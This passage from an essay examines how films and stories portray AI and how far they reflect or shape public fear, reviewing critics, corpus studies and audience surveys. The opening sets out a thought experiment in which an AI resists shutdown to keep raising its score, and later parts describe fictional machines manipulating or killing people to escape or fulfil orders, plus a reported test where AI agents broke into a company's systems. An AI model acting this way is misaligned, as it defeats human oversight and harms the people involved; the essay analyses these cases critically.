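If one more bucket would raise the AI's certainty to 99.99 per cent, its expected score would rise to 0.9999. Flooding the floor doesn't affect the score, so the AI fetches the bucket. For the same reason, it has an incentive to avoid being switched off while any doubt remains.

Soares's argument and Wiener's bottle factory example don't depend on the Disney film or the monkey's paw, and the tales fit the lesson rather loosely. By Wiener's own account, a holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate. A merely literal charm could have produced the £200 in many harmless ways, but this one produced it in a cruel way. Wiener also lists the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, whom King Solomon sealed in a jar. The genie at first meant to reward whoever freed him, but after waiting for ages he decided to kill that person instead. His story is much closer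 to a robot rebellion than to a wish taken too literally. People frightened by these tales may have been thinking about greed or divine punishment, and hardly at all about imprecise instructions.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" fits Wiener's account better than the fables do, because the humanoids follow a faulty directive and no one can take control of them. A critic can also cite Williamson's notes for the story in support, although he later traced its emotion to his childhood.

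### Workers, women and companies

Other critics think the machines in these stories stand for people. Their best example is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Čapek's robots are workers of artificial flesh, mass-produced in an island factory. The factory's manager explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest needs. Governments buy robots as soldiers. After a scientist secretly makes some of them more like human beings, they organise a revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

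Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* three years after the Russian Revolution, and it is easy to see employers and workers in it. The play also reverses the plot in which a machine uses people as means. For most of it, people use the robots as labour without their consent, which is wrong only if the robots have feelings.

Wiener saw the relation between master and slave in these stories. He described a type of man who resents his subordinates for being human and is delighted that he can replace them with a machine, which is efficient, never talks back and needs no consideration. The robots of *R.U.R.*, he wrote, are subordinates of this kind. In the 1960 paper he argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, and the two don't go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome had ended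 up controlling their less intelligent masters. On this view, people fear clever machines as slaveholders long feared clever slaves, and anyone who wants a perfect servant has reason to share that fear.

One can easily make a similar argument about gender in *Ex Machina*, where a rich man locks up robots that look like young women and keeps one as a silent servant. Very little of the plot would have to change if they were human women.

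The fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News, that technology companies behave like the AI in these stories, pursuing one goal without regard to the consequences. He used an example of Elon Musk's, in which an AI whose task is to pick strawberries ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Technology companies, Chiang wrote, likewise try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. He argued that when their executives imagine a superintelligent machine, they picture an unrestrained version of their own business. He thought that both the machine and the companies lack insight, by which he meant the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Since companies don't supply this themselves, he thought governments have to restrain them.

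Chiang could have used "The Monkey's Paw" to make his point, as Wiener did to make his. The £200 comes from the employer whose machinery killed the boy, and a reader can be horrified by that payment without believing in the charm. Some film-makers now make Chiang's point as a joke. In Mike Rianda's *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant takes over the world, and the head of the company that made it remarks that perhaps an "unregulated tech monopoly was a bad thing" (quoted in WTOP's *AI might be watching you, but here are some ways*, 2026).

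Chiang's comparison doesn't show that the fear of machines is mistaken. If organisations with one narrow goal tend to treat people as inputs, that is some reason to expect the same of a machine with one narrow goal. The comparison may even strengthen the warning, because companies at least consist of people, who sometimes refuse orders. Readings of this kind are also hard to refute, because almost any machine in a story works for somebody, and a determined critic can interpret it as a worker and any rich owner as a capitalist.

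*Alien* allows a better check than most films of whether the danger comes from the machine or the company, because its sequel gives the machine's role to a man. In James Cameron's *Aliens* (1986), a human employee, Carter Burke, serves the company at everyone else's expense. He shuts Ripley and a young girl in a room with two of the creatures, hoping to smuggle embryos through quarantine inside their bodies. The android, Bishop, risks his life to rescue them. The threat to the crew is much the same with a man in place of the murderous machine, so the company is the thing to fear, at least in these two films.

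The same substitution damages *2001*, so HAL's story evidently does depend on his being a computer. If a human officer had murdered the crew because he could not reconcile two orders, the story would lose HAL's reputation for never making mistakes and the astronauts' dependence on HAL for breathable air.

### What a drama needs

Isabella Hermann, a German political scientist who studies science fiction, doubts that the machines in these stories tell us much about technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2021), she argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience. Drama needs characters with wills of their own, so writers make AI human-like or autonomous, whatever real systems can do. In her view, people who take these stories literally worry about conscious robots and overlook how governments and companies already use AI to watch people, to score them (for example, to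 decide who gets a loan), and to nudge them towards certain choices by the way options are presented. She thinks fictional AI works better as a metaphor for human problems.

Hermann can explain features of these stories that no fear explains. The human power plant in *The Matrix* makes no sense as engineering, and one science journalist says in NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026) that this has bothered him ever since the film came out. But the plot needed living captives with active minds, so that Neo could wake up and fight. The Wachowskis therefore had to give the machines some reason to keep people alive, even a bad one.

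Drama also limits which dangers reach the screen, because a danger has to be slow and weak enough to give the hero something to do. Bostrom once asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct and nothing succeeds it. He thought this might be much more probable than a heroic victory over invading robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made a similar complaint in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018), a report on workshops with researchers at Cambridge. The contributors included Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who later sorted the hopes and fears in a large number of such stories. According to the report, popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be far too optimistic or melodramatically gloomy, and they usually give AI a human shape. The contributors worried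 that implausible robots would draw attention away from problems that AI was already causing. This was their expert judgement, and they had not measured whether audiences pay less attention to those problems.

*Eagle Eye* is hard to reconcile with the idea that films distract people from surveillance, since it is almost entirely about surveillance. But it does support Hermann's point about drama. The director, D. J. Caruso, would not have had a thriller if the agency had only listened to everyone's phones. He needed the surveillance system to have its own plan to blow up the President, and a viewer could easily come away more worried about the plan than about the listening.

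Dramatic need explains why a story has a villain, but not why the villain was a ship's computer in 1968 and a voice on a mobile phone forty years later. A thriller has to threaten its audience with something they can take seriously, so the choice of villain probably depends in part on what people were worried about at the time.

### From a plot to a public fear

J. M. Tyree, a cinema professor and the editor of *Film Quarterly*, states Sontag's assumption in its broadest form in The Straits Times' *Hollywood’s fresh take on Big Tech titans who went from heroes to villains*: "Popular movies are always reflecting these social anxieties of the day." He was discussing films from late 2026 about people who run technology companies. Aaron Sorkin's *The Social Reckoning* is about Mark Zuckerberg and a Facebook whistleblower, Alex Gibney's documentary *Musk* is about Elon Musk, and Luca Guadagnino's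 *Artificial* is about Sam Altman of OpenAI. Tyree believes these films reflect a worry about power in the hands of a few individuals.

The historian Joe Street says in Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026) that films about technology bosses were young and quirky in the 2010s and have become dark and consequential. Fakti's *How tech billionaires have become Hollywoods new villains* describes a longer change in villains, from the mad scientist to the faceless corporation, such as the maker of Skynet, and then to an entrepreneur with a real name. It also reports that in 2024 Street and his colleague Russ Hunter identified the Silicon Valley capitalist as a new type of film villain. Chiang's reading looks more convincing than it did in 2017, because many of the new villains are the owners themselves, in stories without a rebellious machine.

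Tyree has to assume that audiences pay for stories about what worries them, and that film-makers know what that is, to treat these films as evidence of the public's fears. But film-makers have worries of their own. In *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs*, the journalist Sharon Waxman counts at least six films and programmes attacking the technology industry within a few months, and she thinks the motive this time is personal. She points out that streaming has wrecked the old economics of film and television, and that Netflix, Amazon and Apple are now among the most powerful companies in Hollywood. Disney is worth $187 billion, while investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. "Call it vengeance. Or jealousy," she writes. Waxman and Tyree could both be right, but the films would look much the same if they reflected only the film-makers' own grievances.

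Studios also copy what has already sold. *The Terminator* has had five sequels, and a critic who counts the six films as six signs of public fear is largely counting one success several times. *The Social Reckoning* is a follow-up to another hit, *The Social Network* (2010). The first episode of *Cupertino*, a new CBS drama about two lawyers who take on technology companies, drew more than three million viewers and beat *Grey's Anatomy*. Fakti treats these ratings as a sign of wide public interest, but the show's creators also made *The Good Wife*, and plenty of people would have tried their next legal drama whoever the villains were.

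Even if these films do express widespread fears, critics disagree about which ones. Sontag found terror in the science-fiction films of the 1950s. Torry (1991) found something close to hope in films from the same period, when the United States was developing and testing the hydrogen bomb. He argues that the threat of annihilation gives Americans an opportunity to fulfil their national mythology's promise of a perfected world. Sontag's own view of the genre also varied. In a 1975 interview quoted in *The End of Sontag & Kael* (2005), she called science fiction "full of authoritarian ideas" and accused it of promoting an authoritarian ideal of intelligence. The genre can express both a longing for rule by pure intelligence and a dread of it, although the two conflict.

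HAL was described in two incompatible ways in the summer of 2026. WTOP's list of films has HAL "maliciously eliminating the astronauts", while on NPR he was an example of good intentions with unintended consequences. The first description reflects a fear of evil machines and the second a fear of mistakes, and the film Kubrick released supports either reading.

A more serious film can also have a less frightening villain. Báo Mới's *Thế giới phát chán tỷ phú công nghệ độc ác*, a Vietnamese article whose title says that the world is tired of evil technology billionaires, compares the portrayals of Mark Zuckerberg in *The Social Network* and *The Social Reckoning*. The events in the newer film are much graver than the squabbles over a young company in the first, yet its Zuckerberg seems less frightening. The article attributes this partly to the acting and partly to a script that keeps him in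 the background. It also cites Gwilym Mumford, a critic at *The Guardian*, who thinks that technology moguls no longer make compelling villains. This suggests that screen villains don't simply track public anxiety, since they would then have become more compelling as trust in the industry fell.

The films may also add to public fears. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, an article for TIME, suggests that the new films could either harm the industry's ambitions for AI or backfire on Hollywood. If they harm those ambitions, they will have helped to produce the anxiety that critics like Tyree think they reflect.

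### Fiction as evidence about machines

Some people use the stories as a guide to real AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he explained why this is a mistake even when nobody believes the story.

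A novelist can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 per cent. The scene is unreadable, but an honest forecast would look roughly like it. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and then hundreds of other details, each of which makes the whole story less likely to come true.

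Yudkowsky also puts this in terms of information, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of an idea. He calls the future in *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, meaning it is so specific that its odds start at about 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>, or one in a million million million million million. With 98 bits of evidence, the odds would improve to 1 to 4, and with another ten they would be 256 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth considering. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put us in pods has skipped the first 98 bits, because the idea came from a film rather than from evidence.

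Yudkowsky thinks these stories mostly damage the questions people ask. *The Matrix* brings to mind a long war between two armies, so people ask who would win, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI might have or how much depends on the way it starts out. Viewers of *Terminator 2* plainly didn't take it for a prophecy, since they didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But he finds that they cite it as history, as if the war had happened on another planet. He had done the same. When somebody used a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, he objected that the character had lost most of his equipment, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

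Yudkowsky's warning applies equally to people who dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film. He remarks that a good way to corrupt the debate would be to make everyone start by refuting *The Terminator*. Showing that Skynet is absurd doesn't rule out the danger Soares illustrates with the broom.

A film can still prompt someone to find out whether the danger it shows is realistic. According to WTOP, President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* the week it came out in 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer that can't tell a game from a real nuclear war. Reagan asked his military leaders how realistic this was, and they concluded that it wasn't far-fetched. The government then introduced some of its first rules on computer security.

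James Cameron has been less cautious about his own film, *The Terminator*. "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen," WTOP quotes him as saying. On NPR in September 2026, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, the presenter Scott Detrow largely agreed with him. Detrow connected the film with the growing use of AI in drones in the war in Ukraine, and could not believe that Cameron's old films now felt like important warnings. The drones would be a reason for concern even if Cameron had never made a film, but Detrow's only support for the idea that such weapons will turn on everyone is the film's plot.

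His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, was more careful. The film that scares him most is *Ex Machina*, because at the end viewers realise that they never knew what Ava was thinking. It reminded him of the AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test that July. He had read the agents' messages to one another and found them zany and weird. He said nobody had told the agents to attack the company, but they did so to carry out the task they had been given. Brumfiel started from what real systems had written and used the film to describe how reading it felt, which is much safer than Detrow's approach.

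Brumfiel was less convincing when he said that Ava, like HAL, shows what happens despite the best intentions of an AI's creators. Nathan's intentions towards her were bad, and they strongly influenced what she did. Brumfiel also compared AI with nuclear weapons, saying that their makers all knew they were a bad idea but feared that somebody else would build them first. That is a fear about the people who build the machines, and *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the films his colleague kept returning to, barely deal with it.

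## What counts across many films and texts show

Researchers who count what appears in many films and texts first choose a collection of works, called a corpus, and then sort, or code, every work in it by rules that somebody else could apply. This gives them less freedom than a critic who believes that films about machines express a fear of employers and can choose films with wicked employers in them. The researchers' results can still mislead, because the choice of works and the wording of the rules determine much of what they find, but a reader can at least see where the problems arise.

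### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* and sorted their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| A much longer life (immortality) | Losing one's identity (inhumanity) |
| A life free of work (ease) | Becoming redundant (obsolescence) |
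| Having one's desires fulfilled (gratification) | People becoming redundant to one another (alienation) |
| Power over others (dominance) | AI turning against people (uprising) |

Each hope turns into its corresponding fear when people lose control of the machine. In "With Folded Hands", Underhill might have been glad of a humanoid that he could send away. He can't, so ease becomes obsolescence. The American government wants Colossus to give it dominance, but faces an uprising once it can no longer overrule the machine.

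*Alien* is harder to place because the company never loses control of Ash. In Cave and Dihal's terms, the crew die because of the company's dominance, which the scheme lists as a hope. A fear of what other people will do with an obedient machine has no obvious place among the scheme's four fears.

The pairs are also categories, not counts, so they can't show which fear is the most common. The corpus mixes stories with non-fiction, so a fear in the table may come from novelists, from people making serious predictions, or from both. Cave and Dihal argue that these ideas, however detached from real technology, can influence how people develop, use and regulate it. That may well be true, but a survey of works can't test a claim about causes.

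### Letting software find the groups

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, relied less on their own categories. They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for keywords about robots and artificial intelligence, found 113 films and collected 565 pages of synopses. A program called Alceste reduced the words to their root forms, cut the text into short passages and grouped the passages that shared a vocabulary. It placed 73 per cent of the passages in six groups, which the researchers then named.

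| Group | Share of grouped passages | Some typical words | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 22% | ship, rebel, imperial, falcon | *Star Wars* |
| Antagonist | 27% | grab, door, shoot, truck | *The Terminator*, *RoboCop* |
| Relationship | 17% | human, creation, scientist, future | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 14% | enigma, coop, must, suggest | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
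| Rule | 12% | matrix, phone, ask, answer | *The Matrix*, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8% | computer, soviet, president, military | *Colossus*, *2001* |

The researchers then arranged the groups along two axes, from individual machines to whole systems and from machines that help humanity to machines that threaten it. This produced four archetypes: an individual for humanity, an individual against it, a system for it and a system against it.

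The distinction between individuals and systems is useful because it separates a Terminator hunting one woman from Colossus, which governs through missiles that a government gave it. The "rule" group also includes both *Eagle Eye* and *The Matrix* because a system dictates what people do in each film, although it sends them on errands in the first and keeps them in pods in the second.

But sorting words by program doesn't establish what a story is about. "Falcon" is part of the name of a spaceship in *Star Wars*, and "Coop" is the nickname of the hero of *Interstellar*. Enigma is the German cipher machine in *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing that has no intelligent machine in it. Some of the groups therefore partly reflect franchises. A gunfight probably moves a synopsis towards "antagonist" whoever holds the gun, and HAL may have been grouped with Colossus because both synopses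 contain the word "computer". The percentages also refer to passages, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more, and the table doesn't show that 27 per cent of the films have an AI as their antagonist.

### Small samples of popular films

In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) looked closely at nine widely seen films, each with at least 200,000 votes from IMDb users. He linked the live-action dystopias to pessimism about technology. Films with little violence, in which AI helps to care for people or manage things, tend to be about living alongside machines. Machines rebel mainly in the very violent films that show AI as an independent, general intelligence.

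If that last pattern holds more widely, it is relevant to the difference between rebelling and using people. A machine needs a will of its own to rebel, but Moffat's clockwork droids use people only to carry out a repair order. Nine films can suggest such a pattern but hardly establish it, since replacing one or two of them could change it. The threshold of 200,000 votes also favours heavily marketed films and probably excludes *Colossus*, which few people saw when it was released.

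A Turkish study took the 186 feature films from 2014 to 2024 that IMDb tags with "artificial intelligence" and kept only the most popular one from each year. One researcher coded these eleven films by theme, then coded them again a week later to check for consistency. The machines in the 2014–2019 films are mostly helpers, while the later films show more anxiety about manipulation and control.

The change looks striking until one counts the films. The study gives the code for manipulation and threat to one of the first six, *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and to three of the last five. Suppose that these four films had fallen into the eleven years at random. There are 462 ways of choosing which five films come last, and 91 of them put at least three of the threatening films there:

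91 / 462 ≈ 0.20

Chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about one time in five. Four of the first six films are also superhero films, and in three of those the AI is the hero's assistant, so the early optimism may reflect Marvel's characters more than public feeling about AI.

### How often the machine is the villain

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, an article in the data and popular culture newsletter Stat Significant, uses the largest corpus, more than 24,000 plot summaries from Wikipedia. Its author trained a model to identify which films had an AI character and classify the character as friend or foe. AI characters became much more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and nearly 15 per cent of mainstream films now have one. The AI is a villain about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years.

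Together, these figures mean that about 7% of mainstream films now have a villainous AI. A regular filmgoer sees more villainous AIs than in 1970, but also more friendly ones. If films simply reflected growing public dread, the share of AI characters who are villains would probably have risen too.

The article reports no check of the model's accuracy, however, and this matters more than usual for a result of one half. Let *p* be the true share of villains and *e* the chance that the model puts a character on the wrong side. The share it reports will then be

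*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If 30 per cent of the characters were really villains and the model misclassified one character in five, the measured share would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38 per cent. Such errors pull the result towards half, and random guessing would give about half in every decade. The real share may be steady, but an unreliable model could also make a changing share look steady.

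Stat Significant also overstates the result by describing it as a roughly 50 per cent chance that AI "will seek our annihilation", since a villain may not want that. Ava leaves one man locked in a house, and Ash wants a specimen. The film site Fictionphile coded 61 films by how they end and found that AI completes a catastrophe less often than the genre's reputation suggests. Heroes usually win, so the endings may reflect what audiences like more than how dangerous people think AI is.

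A close reading of fewer films also found that the fear changed little over time. *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, an article in The Conversation whose author also wrote the book *AI in the Movies*, draws on more than fifty films about human-level AI. The films attach the fear to the Cold War in the 1950s, then to the space race, video games and the internet. Films about machines as clever as people are likely to show fears of being overthrown, so a sample that included simpler machines might show less fear.

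Christopher Noessel, who writes about the interfaces in science fiction, found that the average tone of films and television series towards AI is slightly negative but has risen slowly since Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927). For *Untold AI* (2018), a series of posts on his website, he scored tone from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive. *The Terminator* starts out very negative, the *Transformers* films get 0 because their good and bad robots cancel out, and *Star Trek: The Next Generation* gets 2 for its android, Data.

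The rise isn't strong evidence of growing affection for machines. Noessel's list never has more than one work a year until 1977, so the early trend depends on a few films, with *Metropolis* at the very bottom. He scored everything himself and said he didn't understand why his trend line ended just above zero when his average was just below it.

None of these counts is good evidence that fear of AI in films has grown steadily. But their agreement means less than it seems to, because the researchers share so much material. Several of the lists depend on IMDb's tags or votes, and its users are presumably most likely to use the tag "artificial intelligence" when a machine talks or kills somebody. A story like "The Girl in the Fireplace", in which nobody ever calls the droids intelligent, could easily be missing from these lists.

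### What the stories advise

The labels "friend" and "villain" leave out much of a story. In *Untold AI video*, Noessel explains that the larger purpose of the series was to compare what science fiction teaches about AI with the science, and to find the stories that people should be telling but aren't.

*What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, the opening post, describes how he chose the works. He started with examples that he and others had collected at a workshop in Norway, then added titles from a Wikipedia list and a few that IMDb tagged with AI. He left out some comedies because it is hard to know which parts of a joke to take seriously. The list grew to 120 films, series and single episodes, 103 of them made at least partly in the United States.

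For each story, he asked what it implied people should do about AI now. This gave him 35 lessons, or "takeaways", and a story could have several. He coded whole stories because a film with both a good and a bad machine has a different lesson from a film with only a bad one.

The most common lesson in *Untold AI* is that AI will be a useful servant. The next most common are that evil people will use AI for evil, that AI will seek to subjugate humanity, and that it will deceive people. The lesson that AI will simply be evil ranks seventh. The danger that most worried Wiener ranks far lower. "An unreasonable optimizer", a machine that pursues its goal by methods most people would find unreasonable, is twenty-third, and a machine that interprets instructions in surprising ways is twenty-sixth.

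By this count, warnings about bad owners are much more common in screen stories than warnings about careless orders. This supports the critics who think the machines stand for companies and governments. It also suggests that someone who learned about AI only from the screen would seldom have come across the problem of the sorcerer's broom.

To find what was missing from the stories, Noessel read manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI and condensed them into a list of recommendations. He found 22 of these on screen but not the other 27. The stories cover whether people can switch a machine off and whether its goals match theirs. They hardly touch on whether it can explain its decisions, whether somebody can appeal to a human being, who is liable for the damage or what happens to people's jobs. He also found twelve lessons in the stories that matched nothing in the manifestos,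 which he called "pure fiction". These include machines that are evil from the start, that suddenly develop emotions or that want to become human.

Noessel also ranked the works. He gave each one a point for every lesson that matched the manifestos, subtracted five for every myth, and multiplied the total by its score on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews. *Person of Interest* came first, followed by *Alien*, *Colossus* and *2001*, with *Ex Machina* sixth. In all five, a machine uses people or treats them as expendable while pursuing a goal. Noessel repeatedly mocks *Demon Seed*, his standard example of a machine that is evil for no reason.

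The ranking is not strong enough evidence to conclude that stories about using people are the realistic ones. The same person chose the works, worked out their lessons, condensed the manifestos and decided what matched. He had also helped to write one of the manifestos, and it had more connections to the stories than any other. Multiplying by review scores raises the rank of good films as well as accurate ones. He was candid about all this, calling the tagging "much more of a craft than a science". Even a perfect match would only show that film-makers and manifesto writers have the same worries, and some of the manifesto writers have surely seen the films.

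### Fear of losing control in the news

Newspapers offer a longer and more regular record than films do. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and mid-2016, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how optimistic each paragraph was and how relevant it was to AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

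Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Both can be true because a newspaper can run many optimistic articles about medicine and driverless cars while a growing minority of its AI articles raise the fear of losing control.

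The increase is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years. Some of those are probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers chose it. They tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, by checking the paragraphs themselves, and found that about 81 per cent of the labels were right. If the error rate for loss of control were the same, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be false. When they required two votes for military uses, every label was right, but they lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases.

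The workers had more trouble with tone. They agreed 70 per cent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, but even two people guessing at random, each calling seven paragraphs in ten optimistic, would agree 58 per cent of the time.

Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the trend existed outside one newspaper. They trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence on Reddit, a large discussion site. Fear of losing control followed a similar path there. Reddit's users don't represent the general public either, but the editors of the *New York Times* don't choose what appears on the site.

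The researchers defined loss of control partly through films, giving "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples, which makes it hard to separate fear from fiction. A paragraph from a review of *Ex Machina* could count as an expression of public concern, and the film came out near the end of the period, when that concern was rising. The paper's other evidence about fiction is mixed. The link between AI articles and the newspaper's own keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, before most of the increase in fear, but the role of AI in fiction also came up more often over time.

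The series ends more than six years before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover current fears. It does show that worry about losing control of AI was growing in print well before ordinary readers had such a system.

### Three machines coded twice

Two sets of coding rules give clearly different results when applied to the same machines. HAL killed a crew after receiving orders it couldn't reconcile, Colossus took over the world to keep the peace, and Ava charmed Caleb into releasing her. The second column of this table records only whether the machine is a friend or a villain. The other columns cover who set its goal, how it uses people and whether the plot requires it to feel malice toward them.

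| Machine | Friend or villain? | Who set the goal? | How does it use people? | Is malice needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Villain | Its superiors on Earth | As acceptable losses | No |
| Colossus | Villain | Its government, though it adds aims of its own | As hostages and labour | No |
| Ava | Probably villain | Apparently Ava, in a test that Nathan designed | As an agent who can open the doors | No, though it might explain why she abandons Caleb |

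A study that used only the second column would record three villains, or perhaps two and a disputed case, and count them with AM, who tortures people out of hatred. A reader might conclude from the total that audiences fear wicked machines. The other columns suggest at least three different worries: that officials will give a machine orders without checking whether they conflict, that a government will hand over power it can't take back, and that a captive will exploit whoever feels sorry for it. The remedies have little in common, since clearing up HAL's orders would not have helped Caleb.

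The label "friend" is just as poor a guide to whether an AI uses people. Almost any coder would call the Machine in *Person of Interest* a friend, even though it uses typists who don't know they are working for it. Asimov's Machines would probably also count as friends, even though they ruin people's careers. A count of villains would miss both, so it can't serve even as a rough upper limit on the number of stories in which machines use people.

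None of these studies reports the use of people as means as a category. Noessel's list comes closest, with separate lessons for machines that subjugate people, machines that optimise unreasonably and machines to which humans are "immaterial". But the last lesson covers both a machine that floods a valley without caring who lives there and a machine that needs the valley's people for their labour or organs, since their welfare is immaterial to both. Only the second machine uses people as means, because it would be worse off if everybody had moved away. The subjugation lesson doesn't isolate this use of people either, because the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" rule people whose labour they don't want.

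Researchers could study this theme directly by coding whether a machine in each film uses people as means and, if so, how. Two people could code the same films independently and see how often they agreed. They would disagree about some films. Kubrick never explains HAL's motives, so a coder who had seen only the film might enter "unclear" where a reader of Clarke would enter "no". Coders would also have to watch the films or read full scripts, because a plot summary may include HAL's killing of the crew but omit the orders HAL was trying to obey.

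## What surveys, interviews and experiments with audiences show

Researchers have to ask audiences whether they are afraid, and of what, because counts of films don't measure this. The answers depend heavily on the question. People who list their own fears about AI mention lost jobs far more often than a machine that nobody can control. When an interviewer asks them to picture a terrible future with AI, many describe a film.

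### What people say they fear

For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues asked 330 US residents to write down their fears and hopes about AI. The sample resembled the country's population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into themes. The most common fear was reduced employment, with 144 mentions, followed by irresponsible use of AI by countries or businesses with 66 and misinformation with 55. "AI becoming uncontrollable" ranked fourth with 49 mentions, so at most 15 per cent of the participants raised it. On average, participants were slightly more hopeful than afraid.

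In their abstract, Moreira and colleagues nonetheless single out the fear of AI getting out of control. A later part of their study gives this some support. Participants imagined themselves ten years in the future and chose, from pairs of statements, the one they wished people had spent money on. The forty statements came from magazine interviews with influential people in AI. "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" ranked third and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" sixth, while removing bias from hiring ranked thirtieth.

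The two results are compatible. Someone may think extinction very unlikely, leave it off a list of fears, and still want to pay to prevent it, as people insure their houses against fire. But the ranking includes only participants who had read the views of at least five of those influential people before choosing, so it may partly reflect what they had just read.

In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked people in the United Kingdom about eight common AI narratives, the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and non-fiction. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* that a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement. Since only four were fears, at least one of the hopes must have worried people more than it excited them. The hope of dominance is a likely candidate, because power over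 others appeals mainly to people who expect to have it.

Kelley and colleagues ran a much larger survey in July 2019, with 10,005 people in eight countries. They asked people to say in their own words what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. About 23 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as worried, and 19 per cent gave excited ones. The largest group, at 24 per cent, gave "futuristic" answers, which included the names of films and their characters. An answer of only "Skynet" would therefore have counted as futuristic, not worried. This is defensible, since a name doesn't state a feeling, but it may hide some of the fear that people associate with films.

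Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked about films more directly in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in the spring of 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked what AI can do, 624 people ticked "replace human jobs" and 532 ticked "run surveillance on people", but only 228, or 19 per cent, ticked "take over the world". More than twice as many, 527, chose killer robots when asked which images they associated with AI in entertainment.

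### Picturing a future and expecting it

Imagining a future, expecting it and fearing it are separate things to measure, and a survey that measures only one can easily mislead readers about the others. For example, anyone who has seen *Jaws* can picture a shark attack. Hardly anyone expects to be in one, but some of the same people still feel uneasy in the sea.

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, designed their interviews to separate what people imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied a technical subject. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student described a very negative and a very positive future involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely it was, and separately said what they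 expected to happen.

The students easily came up with negative futures. One described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, and thought he had got it from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Another said, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used a film in this way, as shorthand that the interviewer would understand. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves.

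The films could influence even students who hadn't seen them. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another, who never watched science fiction, had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and from jokes on the internet.

The positive futures were shorter and vaguer. Students hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would cook and clean, and many of these futures were hardly different from the present. Only a few students mentioned a film (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*). Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They think students could describe a disaster in detail because they knew a plot for it from films, but had no comparable plot for a good future.

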